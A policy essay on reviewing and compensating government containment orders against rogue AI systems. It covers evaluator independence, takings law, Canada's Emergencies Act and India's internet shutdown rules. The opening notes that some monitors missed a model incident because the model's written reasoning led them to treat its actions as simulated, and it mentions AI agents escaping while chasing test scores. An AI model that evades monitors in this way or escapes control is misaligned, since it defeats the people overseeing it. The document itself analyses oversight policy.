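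The volume of transcripts also makes them hard to review. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff found those in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, so preparing for outside scrutiny had already improved the company's own search. The next search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person reading those 9.2 million at a minute each would need more than 70 working years.

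Public investigators will need their own AI tools, preferably from a different developer, and will need to check those tools by hand. Some of the monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

### Experts with ties to the companies

Few people understand the most advanced models well enough to investigate them, and most of these people have worked with the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic,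 although it used free access to the company's models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

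The access problem seems the most serious, because new staff would not fix it. When access is voluntary, the company can refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. By contrast, Axios says the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident. A state prosecutor's staff probably know much less about AI than METR's, but OpenAI cannot simply turn them down.

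Governments' own advisers can also have conflicts of interest. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses experts from the companies it investigates. After a crash, the manufacturer and the airline lend engineers who help establish the facts, but they may not send lawyers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. Critics have long worried that this gives the companies too much influence over the evidence. The arrangement is still better than an investigation by people who don't know how the aircraft works. An AI board could reduce the risk of undue influence by also borrowing engineers from the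 developer's competitors.

Which ties matter also depends on the question. A reviewer with friends at a developer is a poor judge of whether its model was safe. The same reviewer may favour the company when judging whether a minister was right to shut that model down, while a civil servant may favour the minister. A panel reviewing the shutdown decision needs people with no stake in either side.

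### What outside evaluators may publish

The terms for evaluators inside AI companies changed quickly in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's own risk report.

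Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff have access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

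That remaining right mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The team spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

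The study was about research speed and involved no emergency or government order. A review of a containment order would still face the same dispute over evidence, because it would also deal with unreleased models and security weaknesses.

Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should be able to form their own view without trusting the evaluators' judgement. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. She concludes that a list of redactions is only a partial remedy.

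Legislators have already faced this problem. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. On 4 December White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is sound, because a company's reason for withholding something from its competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

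The NTSB may give trade secrets to a congressional committee, and may publish them where public health or safety requires it. The company gets notice and a chance to comment before publication, but the board decides whether to publish. An AI review board would need the same authority, along with secure premises and a judge to settle disputes over material that might help attackers.

Secrecy should be a smaller obstacle when a reviewer is judging whether officials were right to act. The reviewer would need to publish when officials gave the order, what they thought the risk was, which milder measures they considered and what the shutdown cost. Little of that is a developer's trade secret, so a government that wanted to withhold it would need another reason.

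## Who pays for the damage containment causes?

Even if a review establishes what a shutdown cost, whoever suffered the loss has to absorb it unless a law or an insurance policy covers it. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation, and Sobel's new clause 12 would have let a court order it only after enforcement action. Most claims would therefore depend on general law, and courts are reluctant to make governments pay for what they do in emergencies.

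### Arguments for and against paying

The simplest argument for compensation is that bystanders should not bear the whole cost of protecting everyone. The takings clause of the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Sotomayor (2024), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, quotes the Supreme Court's 1960 explanation that the clause exists to stop governments from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens".

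Having to pay may also push officials towards narrower measures. A department that expected a bill might find out beforehand which hospitals depend on which cloud region. But this works only if the bill goes to the people who decide. In the United States, a permanent Treasury fund pays most court judgments against federal agencies, usually without touching the agency's own budget. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes, not to money leaving the treasury, so making them pay may not change what they do.

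Compensation could also make companies more cooperative. A cloud provider that notices a rogue agent among its customers knows that reporting it could lead to an order to shut down one of its cloud regions. If the provider will bear the loss, it has a reason to keep quiet and try to fix the problem itself.

The main argument against paying is that it might make officials hesitate. Suppose isolating a region would cost bystanders $5 million and prevent an expected $20 million of damage. That is clearly worthwhile, but an official whose department must pay the $5 million, and gets no credit for the $20 million, may wait. According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down during the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared being held liable for trespass, and half the city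 burned.

But the Lord Mayor feared being sued himself, and a law can make the state pay while protecting the official. Refusing compensation can also make officials hesitate. According to The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Reject Police Militarization?*, longtime police chief Thomas Tiderington told the Supreme Court that officers carry an unfair burden when they know innocent neighbours will pay for a raid.

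These arguments all depend on officials thinking about compensation during an emergency, and they may not. In *Caltex*, the judges doubted that legal worries had affected the US Army's decision to blow up an oil depot. If that is typical, a duty to pay would not delay urgent shutdowns or deter rash ones. It would mainly affect what governments prepare in advance.

The size of the bill is a more serious objection. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) argues that governments could easily afford to pay for property that police damage. That is plausible for a wrecked house, but an AI shutdown could cost far more. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion as a result. An order to stop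 a big cloud provider could do damage on that scale.

Compensation can also reward firms that failed to prepare. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses may need a backup system that can immediately switch to another model. A firm that buys one loses little in a shutdown and so receives little compensation, while a competitor that did not buy one is compensated for its larger losses.

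### Why American courts usually refuse

*Caltex* is the leading case. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops were entering Manila, American army engineers destroyed several companies' oil terminals there. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the government owed nothing more, because in times of imminent peril the state may destroy a few people's property to save everyone else's. The judges cited an earlier case in which American soldiers in Cuba destroyed a factory because they thought it harboured germs, and its owners got nothing. If officials wiped a company's servers because the servers might hold a copy of a rogue AI, the company would be in much the same position as those owners.

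Courts have since applied this principle to ordinary policing. In July 2020 an armed kidnapper hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. After he released his victim but refused to come out, police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open its doors and flattened a fence. They did about $50,000 of damage and left Baker's dog blind and deaf. The city refused to pay. A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but in 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award because the damage was "objectively necessary" to prevent imminent harm. The judges recognized that this was unfair to Baker but held, as The Texas Lawbook reports, that a lower court could not put fairness above Supreme Court precedent.

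The Fifth Circuit's test would be harsh on bystanders harmed by an AI shutdown, because a better-justified order would leave them with a weaker claim. When the Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal, Sotomayor suggested a way to narrow the test by distinguishing the oil terminals in Manila, which were about to fall to the enemy anyway, from Baker's house, which would have survived if the police had not attacked it. By the same reasoning, a company could hardly claim compensation for a server that the rogue AI was about to destroy, but a hospital could claim it for healthy machines that officials cut off as a precaution.

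The Supreme Court has never decided whether that distinction matters. Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* reports that in October 2026 the Court declined to hear two more cases about when police must pay for damage. One appears to have been that of Carlos Pena, whose Los Angeles print shop suffered $60,000 of damage when police besieged it for 13 hours in pursuit of a fugitive who turned out not to be there.

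Baker eventually got her money under the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation for property that the government damages or destroys as well as property it takes. Institute for Justice's *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026) dates the final ruling to 22 May 2026, nearly six years after the raid. A state constitution does not bind the federal government, so it would not provide compensation for damage caused by an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

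Large claims against the federal government go to a specialised court, with appeals to the Federal Circuit, whose rulings conflict. In 2008 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim from a wholesaler whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them as evidence against someone else. The judges said the takings clause does not apply when the government uses its police power (its general power to protect the public).

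In *Darby Development v. United States*, by contrast, the court sided with the property owners. From September 2020 to July 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, barred landlords from evicting tenants who had fallen behind on rent. The Federal Circuit ruled two to one in August 2024 that landlords could sue for a physical taking because the ban had stopped them from removing people from their property. They could sue even though the agency had exceeded its legal authority, because it had acted in good faith and within its normal duties. The dissenting judge warned that the government could owe more than $50 billion (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*).

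The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court by its November 2025 deadline. By the end of August 2026 the case covered 2,633 claims, Multifamily Dive reports, and the two sides were negotiating a settlement. The landlords had once asked for $26 billion, but one of their lawyers expected about $1 billion. Part of the dispute is whether the landlords have already been compensated. *Landlords who were barred from evicting tenants during COVID* (Casey, 2026) quotes a tenants' lawyer who points to $46.5 billion in federal rental aid, which the landlords say never covered their losses.

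*Darby* would probably not help most victims of an AI shutdown, because a shutdown order makes a company stop using its own property, whereas the eviction ban made landlords let other people use theirs. Courts usually treat a restriction on an owner's own use as regulation, for which owners rarely win compensation. If officials took over a company's machines and ran their own software on them, the company's case would be much closer to *Darby*. Not every court has accepted the ruling, even for evictions. In August 2026, a federal judge in Seattle threw out landlords' claims over state and city bans, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

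Customers would have the weakest claims, because most of them own none of the property the order covers. In 1917 the US government requisitioned all the steel plate a company would produce the following year, and another firm lost a profitable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A hospital with a contract for cloud services would face the same problem.

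### How Parliament cancelled a right to compensation

British owners once won a case like *Caltex*. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon, the day before Japanese troops occupied the city. In April 1964, in *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, the Law Lords held by three votes to two that the Crown had to pay compensation. The army had acted under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers hold without an act of Parliament. The judges made an exception for battle damage, meaning damage done during fighting.

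The Treasury minister Niall MacDermot told MPs that that exception had odd results (Hansard, *War Damage Bill*). If a commander blew up a factory to keep it from the enemy, its owner could claim full compensation, but the owner got nothing if the commander blew it up to block tanks, or waited until the enemy was inside and shelled it. A containment law that paid for early shutdowns but not for last-minute ones would give officials a financial reason to wait. The American necessity rule already does this, because a government that acts before the danger is imminent is more likely to have to pay.

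MacDermot was asking Parliament to cancel the right the owners had just won. The 12 pending claims came to about £84 million with simple interest, or nearly £160 million with compound interest. He argued that neither the companies nor the army had relied on compensation when the installations were destroyed. The claimants had already received more than £10 million to help them rebuild. He thought it wrong to pay shareholders in full while war widows lived on modest pensions. The previous government had warned the companies in writing that it would change the law if they won.

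Lord Parker, England's most senior judge, called the War Damage Bill blatant "confiscatory legislation", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Damages Bill*. Hansard (1965) records that the House of Lords voted to remove the bill's retrospective effect and that the government asked the Commons to restore it. The government succeeded, and UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* (1965) bars common-law claims for damage that the Crown lawfully causes in war, "whether before or after the passing of this Act".

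The act would not block a claim over an AI shutdown in peacetime. But ministers would probably order such a shutdown under a statute rather than the prerogative, so compensation would depend mainly on that statute's terms. Burmah Oil's experience suggests that a company may be safer with a modest scheme that pays within weeks than with a right to sue for more, because Parliament cancelled the pending claims but did not take back the £10 million already paid. According to a speech in Hansard, the Indemnity Act of 1920 barred lawsuits over measures taken during the First World War but let people claim under a statutory scheme instead.

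### Culled animals and vaccine injuries

Governments have long compensated farmers whose animals they slaughter to stop a disease. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, Britain paid farmers more than £1 billion. Compensation is partly meant to encourage reporting. The farmer is usually the first to see that an animal is sick, and he may keep quiet or sell the animals if reporting it means losing the herd without payment.

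Britain's bird flu rules use compensation to encourage early reporting. The government pays for healthy birds that officials kill but not for birds already sick or dead, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money every day. In 2022 the government began counting healthy birds at the start of a planned cull instead of the end, because farmers had been losing money on birds that fell ill while they waited for officials to act. An AI containment scheme should likewise not reduce a company's compensation because the government was slow to act.

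Some evidence suggests that farmers respond to these payments. The economists Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm found that confirmed cases in the American programme against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, rose when the government's payment was high relative to the market price. Farmers may have been hiding fewer sick sheep, taking less care to keep the disease out, or both. The United States now tries to prevent such carelessness on poultry farms. Since the end of 2024, large farms that have had an outbreak of bird flu must pass a biosecurity audit before they can receive payment for another.

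A cloud provider whose customer's agent goes wrong is in a similar position to a farmer, since it did not create the danger but may be the first to notice it. The developer's position is different because it built the system. Farm compensation schemes also leave out most bystanders. In 2001, rural hotels and pubs lost billions of pounds of business when the government closed the countryside to visitors, and they received little beyond tax relief and small grants.

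Schemes for injured people can exist on paper and still pay almost nobody. The US Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers serious injuries from vaccines, drugs and devices used in a public health emergency. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reports that it received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 because of Covid-19. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives the results up to 1 June 2026:

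| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 |
| Still waiting | 6,756 |
| Decided | 8,004 |
| Denied | 7,855 |
| Eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the decided claims were eligible. This does not show that the programme wrongly refused the rest, since many people fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. But about 79 per cent of the denials were for reasons other than medical proof. The programme turned down 3,081 claims because the required records were missing, 2,673 because they missed the one-year deadline, and 419 because they named no product or one it did not cover. Some successful claimants received very little. HRSA (2025) lists one payment of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

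The ordinary American vaccine injury scheme has a more generous procedure than the emergency programme, under which claimants can only ask the agency to reconsider. In the ordinary scheme, officials can concede or settle a claim, and a specialist judge decides the rest, according to HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026).

A cloud provider's logs show exactly when each customer lost service, so after an AI shutdown the government could confirm most of a compensation claim without asking the customer for records. Working out how much the outage cost the customer would be harder.

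### What insurance would cover

Insurance is unlikely to cover these losses. Sotomayor notes that property policies typically exclude losses caused by a public authority, and both Baker's and Pena's insurers refused to pay. Cyber policies vary more, but many have a similar exclusion for seizure or other government action. They usually cover lost income when a hacker or a technical fault interrupts the systems of the policyholder or a supplier, but an official order to disconnect a working cloud region is neither a hack nor a fault.

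Most cyber policies also have a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, before they cover lost income. A six-hour isolation order would end before cover began. Some insurers cover a shutdown that a regulator orders after a breach at the policyholder's own company, but that would not help the other customers in the building. Even where policies apply, they leave most of the loss uncovered. Parametrix estimated that insurance would pay only 10 to 20 per cent of the large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike failure.

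Whether insurance covers losses from a containment order may depend on the policy's wording, as it did for pandemic closures. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that many small firms' policies covered closures the government had ordered, and insurers paid out more than £1 billion. Most American courts rejected similar claims because the policies required physical damage. Claims for an AI shutdown could fail for the same reason, since a shutdown leaves the machines intact. Legislators could avoid years of litigation by requiring cyber insurers to state plainly whether their policies cover containment orders.

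### A scheme for an AI shutdown

A workable compensation scheme has to treat claimants differently. The developer of the system that caused the emergency should get nothing if the order was reasonable given what officials knew at the time, and should recover its full losses if a court finds the order unreasonable. If thieves had stolen and released the model, its developer would have a better claim, provided its security had been adequate. A cloud provider should recover some of its losses if it reported promptly and obeyed the order. Hospitals should recover their extra costs from the first hour of the outage, and patients injured by it should have their own claim.

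Compensation for other business customers needs limits, or the cost could become unmanageable. Extra costs, such as hiring staff or renting other servers, are fairly easy to check. Lost profits are larger and easier to exaggerate, so the scheme could exclude those from the first few hours and pay half of the rest. It should deduct insurance payments and other public aid, which would avoid the landlords' argument over rental assistance. Any scheme needs a cutoff, so firms with more indirect losses, such as a café near an office that had to close, would get nothing, though this is a little unfair to them.

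Suppose officials isolate a cloud region for 12 hours and businesses lose profits at a steady rate. The scheme pays their extra costs in full and half of any profits they lose after the first six hours. All the figures are invented.

| Claimant | Loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | $3 million in extra costs | $3 million |
| Business customers | $10 million in extra costs | $10 million |
| Business customers | $40 million in lost profits | $10 million |
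| Cloud provider | $8 million in lost profits | $2 million |
| Developer | $15 million in lost profits | Nothing |

The bystanders recover $25 million of their $61 million in losses. The hospitals recover all of their losses, and businesses still have a good reason to buy a backup. For a much larger shutdown, the law could cap total compensation and give priority to hospitals and injured patients.

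The government should pay claimants straight away and then try to recover the money from the developer. The UK's *Merchant Shipping (Oil Pollution) Act 1971*, since replaced, made a shipowner liable for the damage from a spill, for the cost of reasonable measures to limit it, and for any damage those measures caused. Applying that last rule to AI would make a developer pay for the hospitals' losses even though the government gave the order. If nobody was at fault, or the developer was bankrupt, the money could come from a levy on large AI companies, much as companies that receive oil by sea contribute to an international fund for oil spills.

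Making developers pay for containment gives them a strong reason not to report that a system has escaped, because they would expect a bill for everyone's losses. Benjamin Gramig, Richard Horan and Christopher Wolf analysed a related problem in farming in 2009. Farmers have to be careful before an outbreak and honest after it, and a single payment does not easily encourage both. Rules for AI containment could use separate incentives for care and for reporting. In the example, a developer at fault might owe the full $25 million if it hid the escape but only half if it reported within a day, with the levy covering the rest. A fine for concealment would widen the difference.

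If compensation were paid from a central fund, officials would not hesitate out of concern for their own budgets, but they would also have less reason to choose a narrower measure. Publishing the cost of each order would restore some of that incentive. The report to the legislature could list the payments next to the milder options that officials had rejected.

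## What happened where several limits applied together?

Canada's Emergencies Act comes close to having all five limits. It sets an expiry date, requires votes and reports in Parliament, requires a public inquiry after every use and offers compensation. India's rules on suspending phone and internet services contain fewer limits, but they govern disconnection, which many containment orders would involve. Canada has declared one emergency under its act, in 2022, while Indian authorities have cut off services hundreds of times.

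### How the Canadian act works

Canada's Parliament passed the *Emergencies Act* in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which governments had used to intern Japanese Canadians in the Second World War and to hold hundreds of people without charge in 1970. Under the new act, the cabinet may declare a public order emergency if it has reasonable grounds to believe that threats to Canada's security have caused a national emergency. The situation must also be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

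A declaration lapses after 30 days. The cabinet can renew it for up to 30 days at a time, but must first check whether each order is still necessary. When the declaration ends, every order made under it ends too, unlike directions under Britain's amendment 127.

Ministers must ask both houses to confirm a declaration within seven sitting days, and Parliament must return if it is away. A "no" vote in either house ends the emergency that day. Any 20 MPs or 10 senators can also force a vote on ending it.

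Some of the more detailed provisions would suit an AI law. When Parliament votes on a renewal, either house can cancel a single order and keep the rest, which Britain's MPs could not do with the Coronavirus Act. Secret orders go within two days to a committee of both houses, whose members swear an oath of secrecy and can cancel an order themselves. Ben Spencer wanted something similar for Britain's secret cyber-security directions.

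Under the compensation scheme, a minister must award reasonable compensation for losses that emergency measures cause, and claimants can appeal to a Federal Court judge. But the cabinet can cap payments, and claimants must first give up any right to sue the government over the same measures. Anyone who accepted money in 2022 would have lost that right before a court ruled on whether the measures were lawful. Few people seem to have used the scheme, and some protesters sued instead.

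The act might not cover a rogue AI system under the heading the government used in 2022. Its definition of a security threat comes from Canada's intelligence law and mostly concerns spying, foreign interference and political violence, and an AI agent trying to do well on a test is doing none of these. A "public welfare emergency", which can arise from an accident, would probably fit better. It lasts 90 days and lets the cabinet requisition property, which could include a data centre. A court might still have to decide whether an AI system's escape counts as an accident.

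### Nine days in February 2022

On 28 January 2022, a convoy of truck drivers and others protesting against Covid-19 restrictions reached Ottawa, and many stayed. By 14 February about 500 vehicles were blocking the city centre, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026). Other protesters had blockaded border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, which carries 30 per cent of Canada's road trade with the United States. Police cleared the bridge on 13 February. The next morning, police at a blockade in Coutts, Alberta, seized 14 firearms and charged four men with conspiracy to murder. Ministers could not have known then that none of the four would be convicted of that charge.

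The government declared a public order emergency the same day. Its regulations banned assemblies likely to lead to a breach of the peace, and a separate order required banks to freeze the accounts of anyone taking part, without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. They could not make exceptions, and people who had gone home had no clear way to get their money back. Freezing a joint account also cut off a spouse who had not protested.

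Police cleared central Ottawa between 18 and 20 February. On 21 February the House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. The governing Liberals had no majority and needed the votes of the New Democrats, a smaller party to their left. On 23 February the government revoked the declaration while the Senate was still debating it, so the Senate never voted.

None of the act's limits directly ended the emergency. Three weeks remained before the declaration would expire, and the Commons had just approved it. The prospect of losing in the Senate may have encouraged ministers to stop, but the streets were already clear, so they had little reason to continue. The act's limits had never been tested in the harder case, where a government wants to keep its powers after the danger has faded, as France's government did.

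The parliamentary review committee performed worst. The act requires it to report within seven sitting days of a revocation, but Parliament did not set it up until March, after the emergency had ended. Alford (2023), a law professor, wrote in February 2023 that the final report was due on 31 March. Ministers were still giving evidence on 27 February 2024 (openparliament.ca, 2024). The act sets no penalty for a late report and names nobody else to write one if the committee does not.

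### What the inquiry found

The compulsory inquiry met its deadline. In April 2022 the government appointed the judge Paul Rouleau to lead it, and he published his report on 17 February 2023. The page for the Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) lists the deadline as 20 February. The commission reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people, according to the Government of Canada's response to its recommendations.

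Rouleau had no guaranteed right to see the information ministers had received. The government waived cabinet secrecy over it, for only the fourth time in Canadian history, according to his statement (CTV News, *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*). His lawyers had security clearance, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau gave evidence in public.

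Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the government had met the act's very high threshold. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming and thought reasonable people could disagree. He blamed policing failures and poor cooperation between governments for a crisis that was probably avoidable. He judged most of the measures appropriate and effective, but criticised the account freezes for allowing no discretion and giving people no clear way to get their accounts unfrozen.

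Critics questioned the inquiry's independence. The government had chosen the commissioner and written his terms of reference, which told him to consider the "necessary modernization" of the act. Alford argues that Rouleau kept taking this instruction seriously after the case for it had weakened. The waiver also did not cover the government's legal advice. Ministers testified that this advice supported their reading of the act, but Rouleau could not check it, and The Hub accused him of extraordinary deference to a decision whose basis was hidden.

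The objection about legal advice is the stronger one, because a commissioner who can ignore a biased instruction still cannot assess advice he has not read. A review of an AI containment order would face the same problem if officials relied on secret legal advice about what counted as loss of control.

Rouleau made 56 recommendations, including changes to the act. As of May 2026, the act had not been amended after June 2023, before ministers had published their response to his recommendations. The compulsory inquiry produced a prompt public account of the emergency, but the legal reforms it recommended have not been enacted years later. Canada had no upcoming renewal vote that could have forced a decision, whereas the United States had one over phone records in 2015.

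### Why the courts disagreed with the inquiry

Civil liberties groups and two protesters whose bank accounts had been frozen challenged the declaration in court. The Federal Court agreed to hear the case even though the emergency was long over. On 23 January 2024, Mosley (2024), in *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada*, ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. He also found that the regulations had infringed freedom of expression and that the order to banks had infringed the right against unreasonable searches.

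All three Federal Court of Appeal judges who heard the government's appeal agreed with him in January 2026. Their decision, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), describes how the order made banks tell the authorities about customers' property without a warrant or specific procedures.

The judges and Rouleau disagreed mainly about how much evidence the act demands. The part of the intelligence law that the government relied on required a threat or use of "serious violence" against people or property. Government lawyers argued that making vital infrastructure unusable could endanger people as much as physically damaging it. The appeal judges rejected this argument because accepting it could make any blockade of a pipeline or railway a national emergency, according to long extracts in Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post by a law professor who helped one of the challengers. They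 took violence against people to mean bodily harm, and found little hard evidence of it outside Coutts.

The government's documents further weakened its case. Canada's intelligence service had advised that the Ottawa blockade was not a threat to national security. Ministers were free to disagree, and on 14 February the country's most senior civil servant asked for another assessment, but nobody finished one before the declaration. Her memo to the prime minister mentioned a more detailed threat assessment "under separate cover", but she later testified that no such written assessment existed.

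The judges also asked whether ordinary law would have been enough. National Review quotes Mosley's view that the situation was critical and urgent, but that the evidence did not show that other laws were inadequate to deal with it. Police had cleared most of the blockades without the act. Rouleau deferred more to ministers' judgment that existing powers were failing in Ottawa, where the police were outnumbered and tow-truck drivers had refused to help.

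The Attorney General of Canada complains that the courts judged a fast-moving crisis with hindsight. Mosley admitted that he might have agreed with ministers if he had taken part in their discussions. But ministers knew when they made the decision that they had no second threat assessment. The appeal judges accepted that the test was whether the cabinet's belief was reasonable at the time, and found that the cabinet did not have enough evidence to meet it.

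The inquiry helped the challengers, who used its documents and testimony in court, including the testimony about the missing assessment. The government tried to keep this material out by arguing that the formal decision-maker was the Governor in Council, which had received fewer papers than the cabinet. The appeal judges called the idea of a separate decision a fiction, because the Governor in Council is in practice the governor general acting on the cabinet's advice.

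Two limits therefore reinforced each other, although a future government may respond by disclosing less to the next inquiry. An AI law could prevent this by giving the reviewer a right to the papers instead of relying on a waiver. It should also specify whether economic damage can justify an order. The AI Kill Switch Act does this with its $100 million threshold, so an American court would not have to decide whether lost trade counts as violence.

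The dispute is not over. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed, without giving reasons, to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act in 2022*). The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing deadlines up to 10 May 2027 but no hearing date. The final ruling will probably come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

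### India's rules for cutting off the internet

India's central government issued rules in August 2017 on suspending phone and internet services during a public emergency or to protect public safety. Before then, local magistrates had usually ordered shutdowns under a general power to prevent disorder. The rules reserved the decision for the most senior home-affairs official in the central government or a state. In unavoidable circumstances a less senior official could act, but the order lapsed unless the senior official confirmed it within 24 hours.

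Every order had to give reasons, and a copy had to reach a review committee by the next working day. The committee then had five working days to meet and record whether the order was lawful. Each committee consisted of three senior civil servants from the government that had given the order. The rules required no vote, outside inquiry or compensation, and at first they set no limit on how long an order could last.

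The hardest test of these limits came in Jammu and Kashmir. In August 2019 India's central government ended the region's special constitutional status and shut down phone and internet services there. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, went to the Supreme Court because her newspaper could not publish its Kashmir edition. She and the other petitioners could not get copies of the orders, and the government gave the judges only samples.

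The court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India* on 10 January 2020, five months after the blackout began. It held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that the rules did not allow indefinite suspension, and that every order had to be proportionate. Officials had to publish their orders so that people could challenge them. The review committees had to review each continuing suspension at least every seven working days.

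The judges told officials to review the existing orders and withdraw any that failed these tests. They did not restore anyone's connection themselves, so the decision stayed with the government that had imposed the blackout. Later that month officials allowed slow 2G mobile internet, at first only for 301 approved websites. They lifted the website restrictions in March but kept the slow speeds as the pandemic closed schools and sent people home to work. Faster 4G service returned to the whole region only on 5 February 2021, 550 days after the blackout began.

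A second case had challenged the slow service. In May 2020 the Supreme Court responded by creating a special committee, led by the central government's home secretary and including Jammu and Kashmir's top civil servant. Both were senior officials in the governments whose policy they were supposed to examine. Slowing the internet is closer to throttling an AI model than to shutting it down, and in Kashmir this milder measure lasted much longer than the complete blackout.

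### What officials did with the limits

In November 2020 the central government capped each suspension order at 15 days, but officials could still issue another when one ran out. Kashmir's slow service continued for 87 days after the change, which would have taken at least six orders. Access Now, a digital rights group, later found 16 back-to-back three-day orders there in early 2022, covering 48 days in total.

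The north-eastern state of Manipur did the same on a larger scale. After ethnic violence broke out in May 2023, officials suspended mobile internet and kept extending the suspension, usually by about five days at a time. The shutdown lasted 212 days. The violence killed well over a hundred people, so some of those extensions may have been justified. But India has no equivalent of the American *Sloan* ruling against back-to-back orders on the same facts.

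Many states also ignored the duty to publish. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, examined shutdowns from 2020 to 2022 in their 2023 report *"No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food"*. Eighteen states had imposed at least one shutdown, and 11 of them had not published their orders. Of the 127 shutdowns the researchers identified, 54 concerned protests and 37 were meant to stop cheating in exams. An exam hardly seems like a public emergency, but without a published order, few people could contest the shutdown before the exam was over.

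In December 2021, the Indian parliament's committee on communications and information technology reported that neither the central government's telecommunications department nor its home ministry kept records of shutdowns in the states. Officials explained that policing was a state responsibility. They also had not studied whether shutdowns worked. The committee asked for a central database, a clear proportionality rule, and retired judges and other outsiders on the review committees.

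New rules in November 2024 adopted part of this. They expressly require officials to publish each order with its reasons, area and duration, and keep the 15-day maximum. But the review committees are still made up of civil servants, and the rules do not limit consecutive orders. Publication should at least make chains of orders easier to detect.

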